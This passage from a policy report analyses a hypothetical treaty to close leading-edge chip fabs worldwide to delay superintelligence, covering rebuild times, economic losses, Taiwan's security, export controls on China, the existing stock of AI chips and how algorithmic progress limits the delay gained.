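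A treaty that removed the chipmaking machines could probably leave the expensive buildings standing for other industries, because a country with no access to the machines would gain little from an empty clean room. Demolition would still delay any restart by the two or three years it takes to build a replacement, and satellites could confirm that the building was gone.

### The time needed to rebuild

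Wei said in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, with "no shortcuts". That is three to five years in total for a process the company already knows. In July, Wei estimated that a new generation would take five to seven years, including the research.

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production about three and a half years later. It announced in December 2022 that the second would make 3-nanometre chips, and now expects volume production there in 2027, nearly five years later. Finishing a fab can take years even when the building already exists. Intel left its Fab 42 in Arizona unequipped for several years, decided in early 2017 to finish it, and started production in 2020.

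Expanding an existing site can be much faster. In October 2026 TSMC announced one more 3-nanometre fab at Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. Some of the preparation had presumably begun before the announcement, and Tainan also has working fabs, suppliers and experienced staff nearby. A country that secretly kept one fab running could therefore expand sooner than a country that had closed them all.

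These records also assume that ASML is still making machines. At its 2026 capacity, it would take more than four years to replace 280 of them, though a single fab could start with far fewer. If the treaty also closed ASML's EUV business, a cheating state would have to recreate a company with more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006 and its first machine for high-volume production in 2018. Engineers with the old drawings would avoid many of ASML's failed approaches, but they would have to rebuild the network of suppliers. The estimate of ten years or more in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* is plausible if ASML's EUV business closes, but too long if it stays open.

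A state that would settle for older AI chips could also break out sooner. TSMC first used EUV in production in 2019, after it had started making 7-nanometre chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The A100 was made with a process of that kind, and Chinese fabs now make AI chips without EUV. ASML can build about 130 of the most capable DUV machines in 2026, twice as many as its standard EUV machines, and fabs also use these DUV machines for ordinary chips. If a treaty removed only EUV machines, a government could adapt the remaining equipment and might have slower AI chips within a few years. Extending breakout time to a decade would require controlling DUV machines as well, which would do more harm to the supply of ordinary products.

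### What the staff know

Drawings describe a fab's equipment and the order of its steps, but not how those hundreds of steps affect one another. A small change in one may cause a fault that appears only weeks later, when the finished chip fails a test. Engineers learn from experience which faults matter, which machine probably caused them and what to adjust. They raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by finding and correcting thousands of such problems.

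This knowledge affects where TSMC locates production. Wei said in April that the company starts each new generation in Taiwan because production has to work closely with research. Customers have to learn the process too. Wei said in July that when they change manufacturer, designers must test their chips on the new process and wait for the factory to prepare capacity.

Intel long used a method called Copy Exactly, in which a new fab reproduced even small details of an older one, because engineers could not be sure which details affected the chips. The method works well while the original plant is running and its staff can answer questions, but a worldwide closure would leave no running plant to copy.

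American nuclear weapons makers lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some warheads. They stopped production around 1989, kept few records and lost most of the experienced staff. When they tried to make it again in the 2000s, they took years to succeed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the old process had depended on an impurity that the original workers did not know was important.

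Closing the fabs for 20 years would destroy more expertise than closing them for two, even if every drawing survived, because engineers would retire or move to other work and younger ones would have nowhere to train. Fabs making older chips would keep many of the general skills alive. The lost expertise would also slow a planned restart, even one that every government wanted.

### Estimates of the economic loss

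Published estimates of what the world would lose without Taiwan's chips mostly come from studies of war or sudden disruption. The estimates differ greatly because they count different things.

In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that electronics companies would lose about $490 billion in sales if Taiwan's contract chipmakers produced nothing for a year. If the stoppage were permanent, they thought other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace the lost capacity. The sales estimate covers only the electronics industry, not the customers who would have used the products.

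Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, gave a higher figure to the Senate in May 2023. She said the world economy would lose between $600 billion and more than $1 trillion a year for the first several years if a Chinese invasion of Taiwan stopped TSMC's production.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of the world's annual output, in its first year. Its model included the loss of chips, blocked shipping, trade sanctions and a fall in financial markets. It estimated that a blockade without an invasion would cost 5 per cent. Neither figure can be used as the cost of closing the fabs by agreement, because in both cases much of the damage comes from causes other than the loss of chips.

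A planned closure should be less harmful than a sudden one. Governments could give several years' notice, let companies stockpile processors for hospitals and telephone networks, and close the plants in stages. People could also keep their phones and laptops longer. But even smaller shocks have disrupted chip supply. Kumar lists shortages after the 2011 earthquake in Japan and during the Covid-19 pandemic, and explains that manufacturers expand cautiously because demand rises and falls so much.

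The older estimates are too low for a treaty, partly because TSMC has grown since they were made. If it meets its forecast for the last quarter, its 2026 sales will be about $176 billion, roughly three times its 2021 sales. The 2021 study also assumes other countries can build replacement fabs, which the treaty would prohibit. If the closure covered 7-nanometre and newer processes everywhere, a yearly loss in the high hundreds of billions of dollars seems more likely than one in the tens of billions, even before counting what AI might have added to the economy.

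The loss would include the AI boom. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet planned to invest more than $600 billion in AI in 2026, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine*. They could spend some of that money on other things, so the economy would not lose all of it. But builders, power companies and chipmakers have already made commitments that depend on this spending, and their lenders could lose heavily.

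### Taiwan's security

Many people in Taiwan see the chip industry as a "silicon shield". They believe the United States would defend the island because it depends on the chips, and China would hesitate to attack because an attack would damage its own economy. Closing the factories would remove both reasons.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that the shield is dangerous for Americans. TSMC's investment in Arizona gives the United States a larger economic interest in the company, which could help draw the country into a war with a nuclear-armed China. Goldstein thinks that protecting factories in Taiwan cannot justify such a war. If this argument is right, closing the factories might make war between the United States and China less likely, though it could also leave Taiwan with less help against China.

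Nobody knows how much the shield deters China. China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed, so its wish to control the island does not depend on chips. The fabs might also tempt China, although it would gain little from a plant whose engineers had left and whose foreign suppliers had stopped sending parts. Without the fabs, Taiwan would certainly lose bargaining power, because they give other governments a strong reason to listen to it.

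Governments would care a great deal about the order in which plants closed. If TSMC closed its plants in Taiwan while those in Arizona were still running, Taiwan would suffer the economic losses first and the United States would for a time become the main source of advanced chips. Taiwan would have good reason to refuse unless all the sites closed together. China would probably object just as strongly if its own plants had to close first.

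### Who would pay

Krueger proposes buying out the companies but gives no price. TSMC's results and forecasts for 2026 imply an operating profit of about $100 billion for the year. Paying ten years of that profit would cost $1 trillion for TSMC alone. Owners would argue for more because profits are growing quickly, while governments could argue that a ban on AI would destroy much of the future profit anyway. At the low end, governments might repay only what TSMC had invested. It spent $101 billion on plants and equipment in the three years to 2025 and planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion more in 2026.

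Paying TSMC's shareholders would not compensate Taiwan, because foreign investors own roughly 70 per cent of the company and most of the money would go abroad. Taiwan would lose the jobs, the orders to local suppliers and much of the tax. TSMC owes about $18 billion in tax for 2026, at a rate of 17 to 18 per cent. A fair agreement would need a separate fund for Taiwan that paid out for years while other industries grew. Governments have paid to close CFC factories and plutonium reactors, but those industries were much smaller.

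South Korea would have a similar claim to compensation for Samsung and SK Hynix, and the Netherlands would have one for ASML. The obvious payers are the United States and China, which would have the most influence over the treaty, and other rich countries that expected to be safer because of it. But the United States would also have a claim, since it would lose Intel's and Micron's plants, TSMC's plants in Arizona, and the profits of Nvidia and the big AI companies. American voters might see little reason to send hundreds of billions of dollars to Taiwan when their own companies were losing more.

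Money also cannot replace the protection Taiwan gets from its fabs. Taiwan would probably want a promise of defense before giving them up, and the United States has avoided a clear promise for decades. China would regard such a promise as interference in its affairs, yet the treaty could not work without China. Payments in instalments would help Taiwan only while the payers kept paying. Taiwan's best remaining threat would be to restart production. That would take years if the machines were gone, and under an arrangement like the MIRI draft's, China could veto replacements.

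## Export controls on China as a test of denying chip capacity

The United States and its allies have already tried to keep China from making advanced chips. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted sales to China of AI chips and the machines that make them. China never agreed to these controls, so they are little help in working out how to negotiate a treaty. But they are the best evidence of what happens to a chip industry when outsiders cut off its supply of equipment.

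The United States also denied chip technology to the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Kumar says this crippled Soviet precision weapons and caused the country's defeat in the Cold War, which probably overstates the role of chips. China is a harder target because its huge electronics industry will buy Chinese chips if it can't get foreign ones.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites the historian Chris Miller, who says the White House officials behind the 2022 export controls had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI and wanted to limit China's supply. The controls built on two earlier steps and have changed several times since.

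| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government lets ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse |
| 2020 | US rules stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales to China of the fastest AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict some chipmaking equipment, and the United States extends its rules to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
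| December 2024 | The United States restricts high-bandwidth memory and more equipment |
| January 2025 | The United States limits AI chip sales to most other countries, but a new administration drops the rule in May |
| January 2026 | The United States sets terms for selling Nvidia's H200 to China |
| June 2026 | The United States says sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need a licence |

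The January 2026 rules loosened the controls. Officials consider each sale separately, and China may receive no more than half the volume sold to American customers. Sellers must check that buyers do not intend military use, and the US government takes 25 per cent of the price. Brookings found in late February that no chips had yet shipped under these terms, partly because China had not settled its own import rules. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government was still considering H200 sales case by case in December.

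A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would tighten the controls again, especially on equipment. Introduced by senators in April 2026, it would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would apply American rules to their machines directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the bill would cover more of ASML's DUV machines, the older type that China can still buy.

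The Dutch government objects that it should decide what Dutch companies export. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, and the trade minister went to Washington to try to stop it. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Netherlands has itself restricted exports of some DUV machines since 2023, so its complaint is mainly about who decides. A treaty it had helped negotiate would answer that complaint, though ASML would still lose the sales.

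On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which contains a softened MATCH Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes a former White House official who says the softened act would still block several advanced tools that China can buy today. The bill would also ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for 18 months. Companies would have to track their chips, and giving customers remote access to AI chips would require a licence. The House had not yet voted on that text.

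### What SMIC makes without EUV

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on its best process, N+3. Engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis bought phones with this chip, cut it open and compared it with a chip made on TSMC's N6, a 2020 refinement of its 7-nanometre process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found that the two processes pack transistors about equally densely.

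SMIC makes these fine lines with DUV light, which is too coarse to print them directly. The machine prints lines 128 nanometres apart. The fab then coats the sides of each line and removes the line itself, leaving two thin walls in its place. Repeating the process leaves four walls, so the spacing falls to 128 ÷ 4 = 32 nanometres. Each round adds steps, cost and chances for something to go wrong.

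The finished chip is also much less efficient than the newest foreign ones. Apple's low-power processor core does about 20 per cent more work than the Kirin's fastest core and uses 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5. Epoch AI puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of TSMC's 3-nanometre process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* places N+3 well short of the 5-nanometre processes at TSMC and Samsung.

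SMIC does not publish its yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40 per cent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, but that was on an older process. An analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expects N+3 to have "significant yield challenges". Huawei's designs suggest the same. Its main AI chip of 2025 contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 2026 model has two of about 400. One fault can ruin a whole piece, so the share that works falls exponentially with area. If one in five of the larger pieces worked, the same density of faults would let

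0.2^(400/665) ≈ 38 per cent

of the smaller ones work.

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company's fabs, most of which make older chips, ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) counts 15 AI chip companies competing for SMIC's best production lines.

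### Huawei's AI chips and the shortage of memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Together, the chips would have the computing capacity of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year would equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

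Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI worked out its production from the memory it could get:

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

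A third of these chips therefore depend on foreign memory. They are faster on average than the rest, and Epoch AI's figures imply that they account for over 40 per cent of the year's computing capacity.

SMIC could probably make more processors than Huawei can use. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s need 2.14 million pieces of silicon, and a wafer has room for about 140. Even if only one in five worked, Huawei would need about 6,400 wafers a month, roughly a tenth of the capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast. The rest of that capacity goes to phones and to other AI chip companies, but a government could redirect it if memory became available.

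Chinese memory makers are improving. The largest, CXMT, sells ordinary memory that Ahmad and Wagner found in some of Huawei's phones, but it is about two generations behind in high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

Chinese companies plan to make more AI chips than they have so far. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg in 2025 that the company would make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates 430,000, though Huawei has also moved on to the 950. Huawei's rival Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it needs both SMIC's wafers and scarce memory to do so. Huawei says its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead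 of schedule, according to Ma (2026), *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, in the state-run Global Times.

An EUV machine would change much more than any of these plans would. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI does not expect China to have a useful machine until after 2030. The Shenzhen team should need less than the 12 years ASML took after its first prototypes, because it knows the method works.

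### Smuggled chips and front companies

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure.

Huawei also got chips from TSMC, years after US rules had forbidden it. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after investigators found a chip matching Sophgo's inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Officials later told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million such chips for Huawei's front companies. These chips went into many of Huawei's best processors in 2025, so its output that year overstates what Chinese fabs could do alone. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use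 up its foreign stockpile in 2026.

Reuters' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that the June rule on foreign subsidiaries covers sales of finished chips such as Nvidia's. A front company may still be able to order a chip of its own design from TSMC, and two senators have asked the government to prevent this.

Taiwan could help by prosecuting smugglers, but as of June 2026 exporting AI chips to China without permission was not a crime under Taiwanese law. James (2026), in *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*, describes a plan to criminalize unapproved exports to anyone in China, not just blacklisted companies. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) notes that Taiwanese leaders are uncomfortable about restricting the industry behind their stock market boom.

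A treaty that let fabs keep making AI chips would have the same difficulty, because auditors would need to know the real buyer behind each order. If the treaty stopped AI chip production altogether, auditors would only have to tell AI chips from other chips.

### Delay or self-sufficiency

Defenders of the controls can point to how little SMIC's process has advanced. SMIC was already shipping 7-nanometre chips in mid-2022, before the October rules. More than three years later, its best process was still a refinement of that one, whereas TSMC had gone from 7 to 5 nanometres in two years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Dutch decision of 2019 is probably responsible for much of this lag, since SMIC's main handicap is its lack of EUV machines. That is encouraging for a treaty, because a single government's refusal seems to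 have slowed SMIC more than the later rules did.

Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could never have won from Nvidia and TSMC. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and 91 per cent of its revenue came from China. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), also in the Global Times, cites industry observers who call the switch to domestic chips irreversible whatever the United States does. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says tighter limits would only make Chinese companies build their own machines faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but tighter limits would give Chinese companies a reason to do this.

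But China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, so the controls can't explain all of this growth. Brookings made a different case for loosening the controls, arguing in February that AI progress had flattened and that superintelligence was no longer a reason for strict limits. Models released since then have undermined that argument.

Both readings could be right, since they concern different periods. The controls have left China with far fewer AI chips in 2026 than it would otherwise have had. They may also leave it with a more independent chip industry in the 2030s, which a ban meant to last decades would have to deal with.

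Other countries could still disrupt this supply chain. SMIC makes its best chips largely with equipment it bought before 2022, and ASML still services machines in China. Some of Huawei's phones contain recent Samsung memory. If all foreign support stopped, Chinese output would probably fall for a while. But China makes more of its own tools and memory each year, so cutting off foreign support will become less effective.

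### Why a treaty would have to cover Chinese plants

If a treaty closed the leading-edge fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, along with Intel's in Ireland and the one Rapidus is preparing in Japan, SMIC would have the most advanced fabs in the world. Without chips that rely on foreign memory or old stocks from TSMC, Huawei's output for 2026 would be about 990,000 Ascend 950s, equivalent to about 495,000 H100s. That is about 2 per cent of what Nvidia ships, but under the treaty it would be most of the world's new AI computing capacity.

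It would also be enough to matter. At 40 per cent of full speed, one year's production could perform

495,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second

and complete a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about ten times the largest so far, in roughly 19 months. Most of these chips have slow memory that suits inference better than training, so the real time would be longer. On the other hand, China could keep adding chips, and SMIC could switch its phone lines to AI. The United States would hardly close its own fabs on those terms.

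A treaty could leave SMIC out by accident, because a list of fabs based on EUV machines would include no Chinese plants. ASML's records would cover the DUV machines it had sold to China, but not the ones Chinese companies make. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei is also building its own fabs, some of them outside the export controls.

Outsiders currently learn about SMIC's best process by buying a phone and cutting up the chip inside. This would not work for forbidden AI chips, because a government making them would not put them on sale. Inspectors would need to be inside the Chinese fabs and memory plants, with access to production records.

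China would have some reason to accept a treaty that also closed TSMC's fabs, because it would remove most of the American lead in chips that the export controls are meant to preserve. But if the treaty later collapsed, the United States and its allies could return to making the most advanced chips, because ASML's and TSMC's engineers know how to make and use EUV machines. China would have to start again with DUV. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to insist that ASML's EUV business close as well.

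## The chips that would remain after the fabs closed

Even if governments settled all of this and every leading-edge fab in the world, including SMIC's, stopped production tomorrow, people would still have the existing chips and the models already trained on them. The delay to superintelligence would depend on what people could do with those chips, and for how long.

### The size of the stock and who holds it

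*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a May 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Only about 16 million of those were running, because new chips take a few months to install. The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, because chips slower than an H100 roughly offset the faster ones.

The stock has grown a lot since then. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, 65.5 per cent of the total, so the leading companies together shipped about 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, companies would have sold another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the stock to about 42 million by the end of September. One more quarter would add about 11 million,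 more than half of everything sold before 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Governments could therefore account for most of this capacity by dealing with these five companies.

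The companies that build the most advanced models use less than a third of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's middle estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence laboratory and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If governments shut down all five, the remaining chips would still be available to others.

The United States has received 72 per cent of the computing capacity sold since 2022, and China about 10 per cent. Closing the fabs would end the American lead in making new chips but preserve its sevenfold lead in existing ones until they wore out. China might well ask for some of those chips as part of the deal.

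Nobody knows exactly how many chips China has. The New York Times, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, put Chinese companies' holdings at about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but a 10 per cent share of 20 million would be 2 million. Smuggling could explain much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million by then, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total.

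### How long the chips would last

AI chips generally last several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Their exact lifespan is disputed, but many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. There is little direct evidence on failures. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips in a year. At that rate, 62 per cent of a stock would still work after five years and 39 per cent after ten.

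Owners usually retire chips before they break, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI found that developers use a leading chip to train frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after its release. If the fabs closed, no better chips would be made, so owners would keep repairing the ones they had.

The stock is also very new. Epoch AI's recorded sales for 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 42 million. If a treaty relied on chips wearing out, the stock would not shrink much until well into the 2030s.

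### What 10,000 undeclared chips could train

Suppose governments registered nearly all of these chips but missed 10,000 H100-equivalents, about one in every 4,200. At 40 per cent of full speed, they could perform

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second

and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. With 8-bit numbers, which the leading laboratories now widely use for training, it would take about half as long.

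This is a hundred times the cap in the MIRI draft treaty. The same cluster would need seven and a half years to train GPT-6 Astra, which has Our World in Data's highest compute estimate for any model, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But it could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, in about 12 days, since Scher and colleagues estimate that run used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developing a new model would take longer than these figures suggest. Before a final training run, developers test many ideas on smaller models, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to such experiments. A secret team could skip most of these experiments if it copied a known method, but a team trying to build superintelligence would have no finished method to copy.

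Scher and colleagues also think a cluster of 10,000 is large enough that intelligence agencies could probably locate it. A government that keeps many such clusters is more worrying. If investigators accounted for 98.5 per cent of the stock, as the AI Futures Project hopes, they would miss 630,000 H100-equivalents. A single project with all of them could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in about 15 months.

### How fast algorithms improve

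Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less computation. Researchers find better model designs, choose better training data, or work out how large a model should be for the computation available.

The older estimate, a threefold improvement each year, comes from a study of more than 200 language models that researchers published between 2012 and 2023. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* gives it as a halving of the computation needed every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At threefold a year, five years would reduce the computation needed by a factor of

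3⁵ = 243.

Over five years, the computation would fall about 20-fold if it halved every 14 months and about 4,000-fold if it halved every five months.

The next table shows how long the 10,000-chip cluster would need at the threefold rate. The last row uses 10²⁸ FLOP as a guess at the compute superintelligence would need with today's algorithms, though nobody knows the real figure.

| Computation needed today | Today | After three years | After five years |
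|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 11 days | 1 day |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 7.5 years | 3 months | 11 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 80 years | 3 years | 4 months |

Wear would make little difference. If the cluster lost 9 per cent of its chips each year and nobody replaced them, the times in the last column would be about 60 per cent longer.

Newer estimates disagree widely, partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure from December 2025, up to sixtyfold a year, is for catching up with abilities that other models already have. A developer that is catching up can read about the leaders' methods and train on text their models wrote. A secret project could use these shortcuts to reach the level of today's models but would have to go beyond it on its own, so the sixtyfold rate is probably a poor guide to progress toward superintelligence. Karpathy's cost figures for GPT-2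 imply an improvement of only 2.5-fold a year over about seven years, even including cheaper hardware. But GPT-2 is a small model, and some improvements, including the transformer, help large training runs more than small ones.

Epoch AI also finds that the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. That fall reflects cheaper chips and smaller models as well as better training, so it shouldn't be used as a rate of progress in training.

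AI could speed up this research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use was recently doubling about every month, though this measures their use of AI rather than their research progress. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index than the recent trend predicted, which might be an early sign of faster progress, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is a single data point. If AI doubled the pace, so that each year brought two years' worth of progress, the computation needed would fall ninefold a year and about 59,000-fold in five years.

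Closing the fabs would slow automated AI research a little, because AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. But developers could free up many of those chips by serving fewer customers. The stock of chips would stop growing but would still be more than twice as large as at the end of 2025.

A research ban like the one in the MIRI draft would slow progress more directly. Thousands of people now build on one another's published work, while a secret team would have to rely mostly on its own ideas and work that was already public. Nobody has measured how slow its progress would be. If the computation needed fell by a factor of 1.3 a year, it would fall less than fourfold in five years. The ban would also have to cover research by AI systems.

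Closing the fabs cannot undo progress in algorithms. Scher and colleagues add that algorithms will keep improving while governments negotiate, so models trained at their cap when a treaty took effect could be much more capable than models trained at that cap today.

### Scattered sites and home computers

Chips in different places can train a model together, but they have to exchange updates over much slower connections than those inside a data centre. The largest successful run of this kind, which Astral Codex Ten puts at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, still used AI chips. A thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's training run would be about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the largest training run that the MIRI draft would allow.

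Phones and home computers would be much worse for training large models, because they have too little memory and would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another. The AI Futures Project estimates that one frontier training run would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and home computers.

After five years of threefold progress, the same run would need only 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of the world's phones and computers. If there are about eight billion of these, that would be roughly two to three million devices, which would still be very hard to organise secretly. But a large company or a government with millions of its own machines might manage it, so consumer hardware could become a problem for a ban that lasted decades.

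The AI Futures Project is more concerned about growth in consumer hardware. If the total computing power of phones and computers looked likely to reach about twice today's level, its plan would limit production through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they could not train AI. Alexander expects the total to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Closing the leading-edge fabs would delay this, because phone makers would have to go back to older, slower chips. This delay is one of the few ways closing whole fabs would achieve more than stopping only AI chip production.

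### Models that people can already copy

A ban on new chips would not affect the models that anyone can already download and run on a few chips. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which one of these models, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models trail the best private ones in such skills by six to seven months. If governments closed the fabs but let companies keep training and releasing models, the public would probably have models as capable as today's best private ones well before existing chips began to wear out.

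Models also do better when they run for longer. A reasoning model can work through a problem before it answers, and an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, can try several approaches and keep the best one. Neither involves training that an inspector could detect. Forethought's warning about rules that limit only training also applies to limits on new chips, because existing chips can do a great deal of this extra computation.

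H100-equivalents understate how much capacity the remaining chips would provide for running AI agents. They measure arithmetic speed, but running agents also depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data, and both have improved faster than arithmetic speed. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

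When models get better results by running for longer, each further improvement usually takes several times as much computation as the last, and a model that lacks some ability may not gain it however long it runs. A fixed stock of chips would therefore eventually limit this kind of progress. But if the models were good enough to find better training methods, they might not need to run for long before someone could train a stronger model.

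### How much delay closing the fabs could buy

If governments closed every leading-edge fab and did nothing else, companies could keep their chips and train whatever they liked. Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs for language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This growth could continue at first, because the largest runs use only a small part of the existing chips. A company with 5 million H100-equivalents, as many as Google had at the end of 2025, could perform 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in six months. That is 33 times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, so at the usual pace training runs would take about two years to reach that size.

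After that, progress would depend on algorithms alone. The table shows how long this would delay superintelligence, under three guesses at how much computation it would take with today's algorithms. It compares training runs that grow fivefold each year with training runs that stop growing at 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

| Computation superintelligence would take today | Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 9-fold a year |
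|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 9 years | 7 months | No delay |
| 10³² FLOP | 25 years | 3 years | 8 months |

At the older estimate of algorithmic progress, closing the fabs alone would gain between zero and about three years. The long delays in the first column would also require a successful research ban or a natural slowdown in research. Wear would lengthen those delays further, since few of today's chips would still work after 20 years.

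Even the three-year figure is probably too high. Training runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year while chip sales grow only 2.5-fold, so their growth would eventually slow even if the fabs stayed open. A government could also pool several companies' chips and go well beyond 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But closing the fabs would gain more time if better algorithms depend on ever larger experiments, because those experiments would stop growing too.

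If superintelligence is close, governments would gain much more by controlling existing chips than by closing the fabs. Suppose training it would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, companies could train it in about ten months whether or not the fabs closed. If governments closed the fabs and also collected or monitored all but 10,000 hidden chips, the people holding those chips would have to wait about four years for algorithms good enough to let them finish training in one more year. If a research ban also held progress to 1.3-fold a year, the wait would be about 17 years.

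## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the destruction of production plants

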